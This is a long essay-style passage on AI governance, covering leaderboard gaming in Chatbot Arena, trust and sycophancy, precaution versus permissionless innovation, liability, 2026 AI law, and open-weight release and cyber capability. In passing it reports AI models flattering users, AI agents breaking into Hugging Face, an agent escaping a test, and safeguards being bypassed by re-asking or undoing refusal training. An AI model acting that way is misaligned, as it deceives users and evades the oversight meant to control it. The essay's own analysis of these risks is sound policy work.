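LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* addresses luck well. It notes that the two identical copies' margins of error overlapped, and that new votes after release remove the effect of a lucky start. The organisers estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of winning to about 52 per cent. They also criticised the simulations that Singh and colleagues had used to estimate much larger gains. That criticism is fair, since the result depends on how widely the researchers assumed the versions would differ. Their paper also gives a gain of about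 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, which is hard to reconcile.

The organisers' answer on the second effect is less satisfying. They wrote that the Arena helps companies find their best models, which is good for everyone. This is true if the version that wins the most votes is the best one. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such rankings measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users with typical questions, not how well a model performs on long and consequential tasks. The flattering GPT-4o also did well when OpenAI asked users which replies they preferred. New votes would not have shown that it won by luck, because users really did prefer it.

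Singh and colleagues also found that the companies with the most models in the Arena received the most data from it. They estimate that Google's models received 19.2 per cent of the data and OpenAI's 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. The organisers replied that open models accounted for 40.9 per cent of the Arena's comparisons, and that the researchers had counted only 8.8 per cent. The 8.8 per cent covered only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings the researchers' total to 38.6 per cent, close to the organisers' figure.

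The data are valuable because developers can train on them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from nothing to 70 per cent, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it gained little on other tasks. The Arena's organisers objected that the result does not show that a model would gain as much in the Arena itself, because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and another AI model judges the answers. The lack of improvement elsewhere is more important, because it suggests that a company can learn from the public how to please them without making its model much better at anything else.

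#### How far the Arena has corrected itself

The software developer Willison was disappointed by the Arena's first reply on social media. He thought it skipped the most interesting point, that companies could pick their best score from dozens and quietly withdraw the others, which deprived everyone of useful information about how well the companies were doing. Singh and colleagues had asked for five changes, and a year later the Arena had made some of them.

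| What Singh and colleagues asked for | The Arena's rules on April 30, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Companies still receive private results, and may withdraw a version during testing |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Companies may test several, limited only by the Arena's capacity |
| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | The rules give reasons for retiring a model, but no equal rates |
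| Show under-tested models to voters more often | Usually equal chances, with more for new and leading models |
| Publish which models have been retired | A public list |

The Arena also marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which removes most of the luck from the score. It has published some of the votes and the software that calculates the rankings, so outsiders can check its calculations. It has not limited companies' ability to search privately for whatever pleases voters most.

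The correction has been slow and partial. Singh and colleagues first asked the organisers about unequal treatment in November 2024, almost a year and a half before these rules. Arena users could not have seen the problem by voting, since each voter sees only two answers. Researchers found it by collecting records of many comparisons and entering their own models. The organisation began as an academic project but is now a business that has announced a $100 million revenue milestone, so its independence from the companies it ranks matters more than it did.

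### Whether use builds trust

According to Shortform, Hoffman and Beato argue that hands-on use builds trust and understanding as well as uncovering faults, because people who know from experience what works can contribute better to debates about rules. Hoffman told an audience at Wharton that people were not particularly trusting of any institution, and that AI worried them because it acts. Wharton Magazine's *Are you ready to embrace AI* reports that he traced their distrust to a fear of losing agency and encouraged them to play with the technology.

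Researchers can easily find evidence that seems to support him by asking people whether they use AI and whether they trust it, but users can report more trust than non-users even if using AI changes nobody's mind. Suppose 500 people trust AI and 500 do not. Then 400 of the first group and 200 of the second try a chatbot, and nobody's opinion changes. A survey would find that 67 per cent of users trust AI, compared with 25 per cent of non-users.

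The gap in trust between users and non-users grows when dissatisfied people stop using AI. If 100 of the 200 distrustful users give up, 80 per cent of the remaining users trust AI and only 20 per cent of non-users do. A company could present this as proof that people come to trust AI by using it, although no one's trust has risen. To find out whether using AI raises trust, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they started, including those who gave up, or give some people access at random and compare them with the rest.

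Shortform cites a 2024 survey in which the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, questioned both AI experts and the public. Experts presumably know the technology better than most users ever will, yet 55 per cent of them lacked confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, almost as many as the 59 per cent of the public. Among experts, 56 per cent wanted more government regulation, compared with 55 per cent of the public.

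Where the experts worked made a much larger difference. Sixty per cent of those at universities lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39 per cent of those in industry. Industry experts may have seen companies behave well, or people who already trusted the companies may have been more willing to work for them. Either way, knowing about AI did not by itself make experts trust the companies that build it. Experts were much more optimistic than the public about jobs and education, so familiarity may well make people more hopeful about AI's uses without changing their opinion of the companies.

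People also keep using products whose faults they know. ChatGPT grew from 500 million weekly users at the time of the update that made it flatter users to more than 800 million six months later. Few people left, perhaps because OpenAI fixed the fault quickly. According to Shortform, Hoffman and Beato argue that companies with poor safety records lose credibility and market share, but this episode offers little evidence of that. Complaints seem to have prompted OpenAI to make the fix without any visible loss of customers.

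Trust is also worth having only if it matches the model's reliability. Users who tried the flattering GPT-4o in April 2025 approved of a model that was worse for them. Similarly, people in Anthropic's study who had come to believe something false still rated the conversation well. Hands-on use can therefore raise trust when it should fall. OpenAI's published account of its mistake probably gave people a sounder basis for judgment than the ratings did, because it described what the company had ignored and how it would make such decisions in future.

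### Which faults people find

In these cases, the number of users matters less than whether a user can recognise a fault and has a reason to report it.

| Fault | Can the person affected see it? | Who exposed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | Yes, though many people liked it | Users, by complaining publicly | OpenAI restored the old model within five days |
| Invented facts | Yes, by checking | Users, soon after ChatGPT's release | Common in OpenAI's tests three years later |
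| A Llama 4 version tuned for the Arena | Yes, by comparing versions | Users | Meta admitted it, and the Arena has a rule against a similar trick |
| Poor replies to people in crisis | Rarely | OpenAI and clinicians, from records and tests | A large but uncertain improvement in seven weeks |
| Private testing in the Arena | No | Researchers, from many comparisons | Partial changes within a year |
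| The 2026 jailbreak of Anthropic's models | Those who exploit it can, but they gain by silence | Amazon's chief executive | The government cut off foreign users |

Public use works best on faults that are frequent, visible and annoying, which are also the faults a developer can most easily find before release once it knows what to look for. The public's main contribution in April 2025 was to show OpenAI that it had been looking for the wrong thing. This was valuable, but OpenAI would have needed it less if it had paid more attention to its own expert testers.

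Slow harms are much harder for users to report. A person who becomes dependent on a chatbot over six months has no single bad answer to complain about, and may be satisfied throughout. Private harms are also hard to report. If a man shares his delusions only with ChatGPT, nobody else sees that it agrees with him. In both cases the evidence is in the company's records, but someone has to decide to search them. OpenAI searched its records for signs of psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence, and now tests each new model on all three before release.

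Mass use can expose rare faults that testers miss, but ordinary ratings do little to help the developer notice them. If 100 million people rate the replies they receive and ten of those replies recommend a dangerous dose, ten complaints barely change the average. The developer will find such faults only if it examines each serious report, which is how doctors learn of rare reactions to a drug. The gravest failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face, were discovered without the public's help.

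## Whether rules should come before release or after

A government that waits for users to complain before it makes rules will learn of some dangers late. It could instead check a technology before people can use it. In the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation*, the American policy analyst Adam Thierer calls this choice "the permission question", meaning whether inventors need officials' approval before they release something new.

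Under the precautionary principle, rules come before release, and society holds a technology back until someone has shown that it is acceptably safe. Permissionless innovation lets anyone try a technology without prior approval, and the law deals with harms as they appear.

### The case for each principle

Precaution makes most sense when a harm cannot be undone, because a mistaken release then does more harm than a mistaken delay. In 1960 a company asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. The drug was still not on general sale in the United States when European doctors linked it to severe birth defects in thousands of children. Precaution also places the burden of proof on the company, which knows the product best and profits from it.

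The case for permissionless innovation starts with the people whom delay harms. A regulator that approves a drug that kills 1,000 people will face an inquiry, but nobody can identify the 1,000 people a delayed drug would have saved, so officials have a reason to refuse too often. Nobody can prove in advance how people will use a general-purpose tool, so requiring such proof may amount to a ban. Thierer argues that a precautionary default leads to fewer services, worse goods, higher prices and slower growth.

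Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, similarly credits America's lead in using AI partly to the permissive policy the federal government adopted in the 1990s, and says more cautious countries, particularly in Europe, lost talent. This is weak evidence about regulation, because the United States also had more venture capital and a large market with one main language.

Opponents of precaution usually attack its strictest form. Thierer defines precaution as holding an invention back until its developers can prove that it will not harm any person, group, law, norm or tradition. Hoffman, speaking to Marketplace, compared it to refusing to drive to the supermarket until somebody proves that nothing can go wrong. The version that governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio is much milder, and someone can accept it while rejecting Thierer's. It holds that where serious or irreversible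 damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

Thierer's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022) compares the two defaults to red and green traffic lights and acknowledges many hybrids between them. *Superagency* is a hybrid closer to green. The Kirkus review lists permissionless innovation among the ideas the book promotes, but Hoffman accepts that rules will follow. In Inc.'s *Here's How LinkedIn Co-Founder Reid Hoffman Says AI Needs to Be Regulated* (2025), he praises seat belts and says governments should regulate in response to "what we can actually see" rather than what they imagine could happen.

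### What Hoffman would have governments do

Hoffman treats his plan for terrorist footage on social media, with its audited viewer counts and rising fines, as a model for regulation in general. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that a regulator should first name the harm it wants to prevent, then decide how to measure it, and leave the remedy to the company.

This design works well for harms that grow with their audience and can be counted. It keeps a rule from going out of date when the technology changes, and it rewards whoever finds the cheapest remedy. It works badly where the number of people reached is a poor measure of the damage. A chatbot that gives one person usable instructions for making anthrax has done more harm than one that tells a million people a bad joke. Penalties must also account for undetected breaches. If auditors find only a quarter of breaches, the fine has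 to be four times the harm to deter as well as a fine equal to the harm would if they found every breach.

Hoffman wants companies to be "audited by your own auditors", which leaves them free to choose lenient ones. *Regulatory Markets*, by Hadfield and Clark, proposes a stricter arrangement in which the government licenses private regulators and requires companies to buy their services. A private regulator that approved everything would risk its licence. Hadfield and Clark also worry that if industry writes the technical standards, it will make decisions about values that should be made by people accountable to voters. Hoffman would address the government's lack of expertise by bringing in technologists, but he says less about who should decide which harms count.

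He would mostly regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Asked about predatory business models, he imagined a company using AI to persuade more people to smoke. He would forbid only "really bad harm at scale" and deal with other cases through measures such as warning labels. The United States already regulates many uses this way. According to Communications of the ACM, no central authority approves new AI systems, and existing agencies cover their own fields, with the FDA overseeing health applications, the Securities and Exchange Commission automated trading, and NHTSA cars. General chatbots fit this arrangement less neatly, since people ask them about chest pains even though they aren't sold as medical devices.

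Hoffman makes an exception for the developers of the largest models, who he thinks should have safety plans. They should be able to tell officials which bad outcomes they are trying to prevent, what they have done and what they have learned. This is why he thought President Biden's executive order "very well developed and handled". The administration had asked the leading laboratories for red teaming, security plans and monitoring of very large projects, and Hoffman expected most companies to continue these practices without the order. He also told Fortune that it was time to ease up on Biden's regulation of technology. The two positions are compatible because the order sought tests and information without requiring anyone to apply for a licence.

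His opinion of the European Union (EU) is much lower. He told European leaders that if AI is a football match between China and America, Europe is trying to be the referee, who never wins and whom few people like. He thought that GDPR, the EU's data protection law, amounted to telling AI companies not to build there, and he predicted that Europe would keep setting up committees to decide what to allow. The comparison is a fair warning about Europe's industry, but referees also make the players follow the rules. European rules bind American companies that sell in Europe, so the EU can influence how they behave without having a leading laboratory of its own.

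Hoffman doubts that any regulator can keep up with software by approving products one by one. According to Shortform, the book proposes "adaptive regulation", which sets broad principles and revises them based on results, and specialised oversight bodies with technical expertise and legal authority. Such bodies are compatible with Hoffman's doubt if they set goals and check results without approving each release.

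Hoffman would guard against a few risks in advance and learn from the many others, which raises a harder problem. He objects to open weights because of what a terrorist could do with them, though he otherwise tells regulators to avoid imagined cases of this kind. He is right to make the exception, since nobody should wait for the first anthrax attack. But somebody has to decide beforehand which harms are too grave to wait for, and that takes some of the foresight he says regulators lack.

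Governments can prepare without deciding every rule beforehand. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a passage quoted by Inc. that "there will surely be some crisis", and that society should already have policy ideas and a transparency regime when it comes. A report from Georgetown Law (2025) describes regulators' current tools as reactive and poorly suited to experiment, and says their results are sometimes out of date by the time they arrive. It recommends letting regulators act sooner and experiment. The history of seat belts supports both views, because Americans waited twelve years for a rule after carmakers had begun to sell them. By contrast, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the instinct to legislate usually goes further than is justified.

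### Benchmarks as a form of regulation

Hoffman's advice to benchmark a technology before drafting laws for it implies that tests can serve some of the purposes of law. According to SoBrief's online summary of *Superagency*, Hoffman and Beato value benchmarks because they move developers beyond merely complying to continuously improving. Suppose a law requires a chatbot to refuse 90 per cent of requests for help with a weapon. A company whose chatbot refuses 91 per cent can stop there, but if a public ranking shows a rival at 97 per cent, the company has a reason to keep improving.

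In Conversations with Tyler's *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Hoffman who should be liable when a chatbot helps someone build a bomb. Hoffman answered that an extensive set of safety tests should determine this. The company would be responsible for requests the tests cover, and anyone who found a trick outside them would be responsible for using it. He also thought companies should be liable wherever they can protect people much better than people can protect themselves, for example by ensuring an assistant never books a holiday without asking.

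Hoffman's rule gives companies a clear target, and it would punish a developer that ignored a known danger. But the case for mass use is that the public encounters faults no tester foresaw. Those faults would not be in the test set, so the company would not pay for the harm they cause. The company would also have a reason to keep the test set small, so the rule needs an independent body that adds each newly discovered fault.

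Lawfare argues for an AI benchmarking consortium modelled on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American organisation that insurers fund to crash-test cars and publish ratings. The consortium would keep developing new measures of what AI models can do and pass the results to regulators, who otherwise know much less about the models than the laboratories do. Insurers pay when cars crash, so they have little reason to write easy tests.

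Abdu and Jacobs note in an essay for the Yale Journal of Law and Technology that AI companies play a key part in designing and marketing the evaluations of their own products. They argue that companies describe benchmarks in the language of technical standards to make their own expertise look like a legitimate source of rules.

A test may also measure the wrong thing. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of a decade of research, found misaligned incentives, doubts about whether tests measure what they claim to, and developers who game the results. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, by Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, examined whether tests of AI agents suit government work, which has strict legal and procedural requirements. A welfare office, for example, has to follow the proper procedure and give reasons when it refuses a claim. A test that records only whether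 an agent finished processing the claim doesn't check whether it met either requirement.

The difficulty grows when developers train on the tests, as some can with data from Chatbot Arena. Gasser (2026) explains in *AI's Measurement Trap* that a benchmark can feed directly into the reward a model learns to maximise, so the model adapts to the test without any engineer having to study it. Gasser thinks better benchmarks would reduce the problem but could not end it.

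Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) conclude in *The Law of Evaluation* that governments should rely on continuing evaluation with a basis in law, because static benchmarks and short trials reveal little about how systems perform in real use. This is close to iterative deployment, except that outsiders would have a legal right to the evidence. Hoffman and Beato could accept this proposal without giving up any of their argument.

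### A disaster the company cannot pay for

Penalties after the fact deter a company only as far as it can pay them. Suppose a firm worth $50 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is

0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

If the disaster happens, the firm can lose no more than everything it has, so its expected liability is at most

0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million

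A firm that cares only about its own money will spend up to $500 million to remove the risk, even though removing it is worth up to $1 billion to society as a whole. The firm will therefore skip any precaution that costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

| Cost of removing the risk | Worth it for the firm? | Worth it for society? |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | Yes | Yes |
| $700 million | No | Yes |
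| $1.2 billion | No | No |

Raising the fine does not help, because the disasters at issue would already bankrupt the firm. The larger the disaster, the more harm the firm would be unable to pay for. If the harm were $1 trillion, the firm would pay for at most a twentieth of it. Yudkowsky and Soares fear human extinction, which would leave no court to hear a claim.

Small companies have the same problem with smaller disasters. Cowen told Hoffman that there is "always a thinly capitalized corporation", meaning one with almost no money. If a company with $10 million ran the same 1 per cent risk, its expected liability would be at most $100,000. Hoffman replied that corporations have owners and boards, and that the law should make some person answerable for every AI system. That would help to identify who was at fault, but shareholders normally lose only what they invested, so identifying them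 would not compensate the victims.

A government can close the gap by acting before the disaster. It could require the firm to insure itself for the full $100 billion. A fair premium would be about $1 billion, falling to almost nothing once the firm removed the risk, so the $700 million precaution would pay for itself. But insurers might refuse to cover a risk that nobody knows how to price, and the requirement would then act as a ban.

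A regulator could also require the precaution and fine firms that leave it out, even if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the maximum fine is $600 million and inspectors catch half of all offenders. Skipping the precaution then costs a firm $300 million in expected fines plus $500 million in expected liability, or $800 million in total, so the firm will spend $700 million on the precaution instead. This works only if the regulator can identify the right precaution in advance, which Hoffman doubts.

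He could fairly answer that a $100 billion disaster is one of the extreme cases he wants governments to guard against from the start. The example is a stronger objection to his general preference for penalties over instructions. It also shows why he cannot rely on commercial pressure in these cases, since the firm's customers may be happy until it fails.

### The law in October 2026

Governments have not settled on one answer. The main laws and agreements combine checks before release with duties that begin when something goes wrong.

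| Law or agreement | Timing | Binding? | Closeness to Hoffman's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, with fines | Close on safety testing and incident reports, but aimed at the technology |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes, once in force | Aimed at uses, but mostly apply before sale |
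| EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery | From December 2026 | Yes | Responds to a harm people have seen, but by prohibition |
| Illinois's audit law | Enacted | Yes | Close, because it relies on auditors |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | No | Auditors without penalties |

The EU's AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A firm with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. The Commission can fine a firm for not running a required test, so it does not have to wait for a disaster that the firm could not pay for.

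The reporting duty is the part that best fits the book, since it would make regulators learn from what actually happens. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the duty's reach depends on the definition of a serious incident, which is legally uncertain. The Act describes an incident that leads to harm such as death, damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent's escape from a test might therefore not count if the agent was caught before it did any damage, although regulators need such warnings. The institute recommends interpreting the duty according to its purpose and giving companies stronger reasons to report voluntarily.

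The Act's rules for high-risk systems cover uses such as hiring and credit, which is where Hoffman thinks regulation belongs. But they require providers to show that a system complies before they sell it, and he doubts that this kind of approval suits software. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law in force since July 27 postponed these duties, some to December 2, 2027 and the rest to August 2, 2028. The delay gives Europe more time to learn from experience, but it will learn little unless somebody records the harms in the meantime. The same law bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2, 2026. People had complained about such images long before legislators acted, so this rule came after the harm was known, as Hoffman recommends.

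American states have gone further than the federal government. Illinois's AI law requires audits, which makes one of Hoffman's main ideas a legal duty. The effect will depend on what auditors have to measure and what happens to companies that fail. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and developers have to register from November. Registration lets a government know who is building powerful models before it decides what else to require of them, so it suits regulators who expect to learn as they go.

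The White House accord of September 29, 2026 resembles Hoffman's proposals most closely in form. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, much as companies have for their accounts. But the law enforces financial audits, while NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. President Trump called it "morally binding". A company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no fine, so the accord lacks the rising penalties that Hoffman relies on to make companies look for solutions.

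Trump promised to appoint someone to oversee the accord, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). On October 4 he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Without a new law, Clayton can ask the six companies for their audits, but the accord gives him no way to make the companies hand them over.

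## How widely the most capable systems should be released

Even if an auditor finds that a model is dangerous, someone still has to decide who can use it. A company can keep a model for its own staff, give it to selected users, offer it to the public as a service with safeguards, or publish its weights so that anyone can download it. These options differ mainly in what the developer can still do if something goes wrong.

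| Access | Who can use the model | Who can study it | What the developer can do about a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff | Staff, and any evaluators the company admits | Change or delete the model |
| Selected users | Approved customers | Customers can test its behaviour | Watch how customers use it, change it, or cut them off |
| Public service with safeguards | Almost anyone | Anyone can test its behaviour | The same, across millions of users |
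| Open weights | Anyone with a suitable computer | Anyone can test its behaviour and examine its parameters | Publish a better version, while the old copies remain |

A company can also release one model under two of these arrangements, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity danger. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The public can still use it for ordinary tasks such as preparing a tax return.

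### Where Hoffman stops

Hoffman calls for AI to have billions of users, but he does not call for open weights. Deven Parekh, who chaired his talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, asked how anyone could regulate a model that runs on a mobile phone. Hoffman answered that developers should be "cautious and evaluative" about what they publish. He did not say what to do about models already on people's phones, and there may be little anyone could do.

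He feared that people would alter the weights, as in his anthrax example, and thought outsiders learned little from them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that people who hold a model's weights can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task in AISI's tests, and the testers got round this by asking again a few times. But AISI also writes that some safety research, including part of its own, requires the weights.

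Hoffman suggested such research himself in the same talk: comparing DeepSeek's own service with the DeepSeek model run independently, which reveals Chinese censorship. Nobody could do this if DeepSeek had kept its weights private, so his claim that open weights offer no analytic benefit is too strong, although his anthrax example is still valid.

A larger difficulty for Hoffman's position is that Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models. He told his audience that if Americans did not build AI, others such as DeepSeek would. By the same reasoning, keeping every American company's weights private would delay the spread of a dangerous ability but not prevent it.

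### The case for publishing weights

Advocates of open models argue that defenders need them as much as attackers do. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it had no access to sufficiently capable frontier models, according to Philip Rathle of the software company Neo4j, quoted in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* (2026). A policy that gives the best models only to approved customers has to identify the defenders in advance, and Hugging Face could not have known that it would need one of those models that week.

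Openness also allows outside scrutiny. Mazin Gilbert, who runs the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, told Cybernews that everyone can see the vulnerabilities in an open model and so can fix them. This is a good argument for ordinary software, where a programmer can read the faulty line and correct it, but a weaker one for a model's parameters, because researchers can examine billions of numbers without finding what makes the model invent court cases.

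Independence from the developer is a simpler benefit of open models. AISI notes that a hospital or a bank can run an open model on its own machines without sending data to the developer, and that nobody can change or withdraw the model afterwards. The foreign customers who lost access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 would have valued this independence. Open models can also be cheaper. Cybernews reports that the online bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 per cent when it moved 2,000 engineers from American services to Chinese open-weight models.

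Open models also give people an alternative to the few companies that would otherwise control access. Microsoft, on whose board Hoffman sat, signed the July 2026 letter defending open models along with Mistral AI and Palantir, and so publicly showed more enthusiasm for them than he had. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, responded to such arguments by saying that open weights carry "more risk by definition". Both sides have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Microsoft earns money from hosting other companies' models.

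### The case for restriction

The case for restriction rests on the few people who want to do great harm. Suppose 800 million people use a chatbot and one in 10 million of them, or 80 people, wants to build a biological weapon. If safeguards stop 95 per cent, four get through, and the company can search its records for those four. If the company publishes the weights, all 80 can remove the safeguards and work in private. AISI calls the risk from models with published weights "persistent and irreversible".

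Restricting release can also let defenders use a model before attackers do. Mozilla had early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and made 14 months' worth of security fixes to Firefox in 30 days, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* (2026). CryptoSlate argues that the order of access was decisive, because attackers who got the model first could have found and combined the flaws before Mozilla knew of them.

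In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher who used to sit on OpenAI's board, agrees that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new pathogens, that some people will try, and that society is not ready to stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang draw from these risks. They want governments to track advanced chips, companies to lock down the weights of dangerous models, and developers to build safeguards, all to keep such models from malicious people indefinitely.

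### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would address catastrophic risk mainly through resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong, whoever caused it. For example, a hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can recover from an attack whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese one or none at all. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they expect it to transform society while people remain in control of it.

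The argument for broad release depends on people having time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI changes the world only when people build it into products and reorganise their work around it, which took nearly 40 years with electric power in factories. Organisations adopt AI especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. Such failures make hospitals and regulators cautious, which gives people time to adapt.

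Narayanan and Kapoor also partly support Hoffman and Beato. They point out that developers missed faults that look obvious in hindsight. The public discovered almost immediately that the early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved wildly in long conversations, apparently because nobody at the company had expected people to talk to it for more than a few turns.

"AI as Normal Technology" opposes drastic measures to prevent superintelligence because they would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. A later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, on whether AI requires extraordinary government intervention, grants that people may misuse AI but compares what it would take to prevent this with what it took to control nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls required a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military force, and they were somewhat enforceable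 only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas copying a model file requires no comparable material.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, take a milder position. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI ability once it has spread to a given extent. They recommend it alongside restriction, which blocks good uses as well as bad ones and which they think becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced AI.

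The weak point in the argument from slow adoption is that attackers can adopt technology faster than defenders. A water company has to find the money, test a new system and train its staff, while a thief can use a new model on the day it is released. Slow adoption therefore delays many of the benefits of AI and much of the defence against it, but may not delay the attacks. Resilience is still worth building, but people cannot assume they have decades to build it.

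### Adaptation buffers

Toner proposes some restriction, with a deadline. Her "adaptation buffer" is the time between when a dangerous ability first appears in frontier models and when it becomes widely available. During that time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

The buffer ends because the price of matching a given model falls quickly, even while the price of training the best one rises. An ability that at first needs one of the world's largest computing clusters may run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner asks readers to imagine that bomb-makers needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with a few enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would similarly have to become more intrusive as they became less effective.

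She therefore separates two aims that people often confuse. A government can learn who is building the world's most powerful model by watching the companies with the largest clusters, and export controls on chips may help. To prevent anyone from ever using AI to engineer smallpox, it would have to watch every person who could assemble eight chips in a basement. Yudkowsky and Soares propose limits at about that scale, though because they fear superintelligence rather than terrorism.

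For cybersecurity, she suggests teaching operators of critical infrastructure what attacks to expect, building the best models into defensive software, and planning for recovery after a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks earlier, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

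Two things can lengthen a buffer. Developers can keep new abilities private for a while, and researchers can forecast those abilities earlier. If F is the warning before a closed model first has an ability, L is the time open models normally take to catch up, and D is any further delay before a developer publishes its weights, then

length of the buffer = F + L + D

Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, especially if several new dangers arrive within a few years. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer suddenly. She does not apply the idea to AI systems that escape human control, because people have long dealt with criminals who have new tools but have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves.

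### How far open models trail

Researchers can measure how far open models trail closed ones (L) by counting the months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open one that matches it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general ability. Using this index, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

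AISI tested models' cybersecurity abilities on 70 short tasks and several simulated company networks. On the short tasks, the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. AISI estimates that taking over one of the networks, which requires 32 steps, would take a human expert 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

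Other estimates are similar. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 on cybersecurity, but found its overall ability closer to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The Decoder reported a study by Lyptus Research that put the lag at 5.7 months. Alexander Barry of Epoch AI assessed GLM-5.3, released two months after GLM-5.2, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

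| Who measured | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | General | 6 months |
| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Lyptus measured hacking ability by how long a human would need for the tasks a model can do, and found that this time had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Since the best open model also lags the best closed one by 5.7 months, it can do tasks about half as long. If the closed model can do a three-hour task, the open one can do a task of about an hour and a half.

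A lag of months can also hide a large difference in ability. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* placed it "significantly below" the newest frontier models. Its overall score was 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, as Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. It reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5, according to TechInformed. But a model that is far behind can still be dangerous, and the institutes judged Kimi K3 able to attack small, badly defended company systems on its own once someone had directed it and given it network access.

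The open models are also cheaper. AISI estimated that a full attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with either Anthropic model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

### What defenders can finish in time

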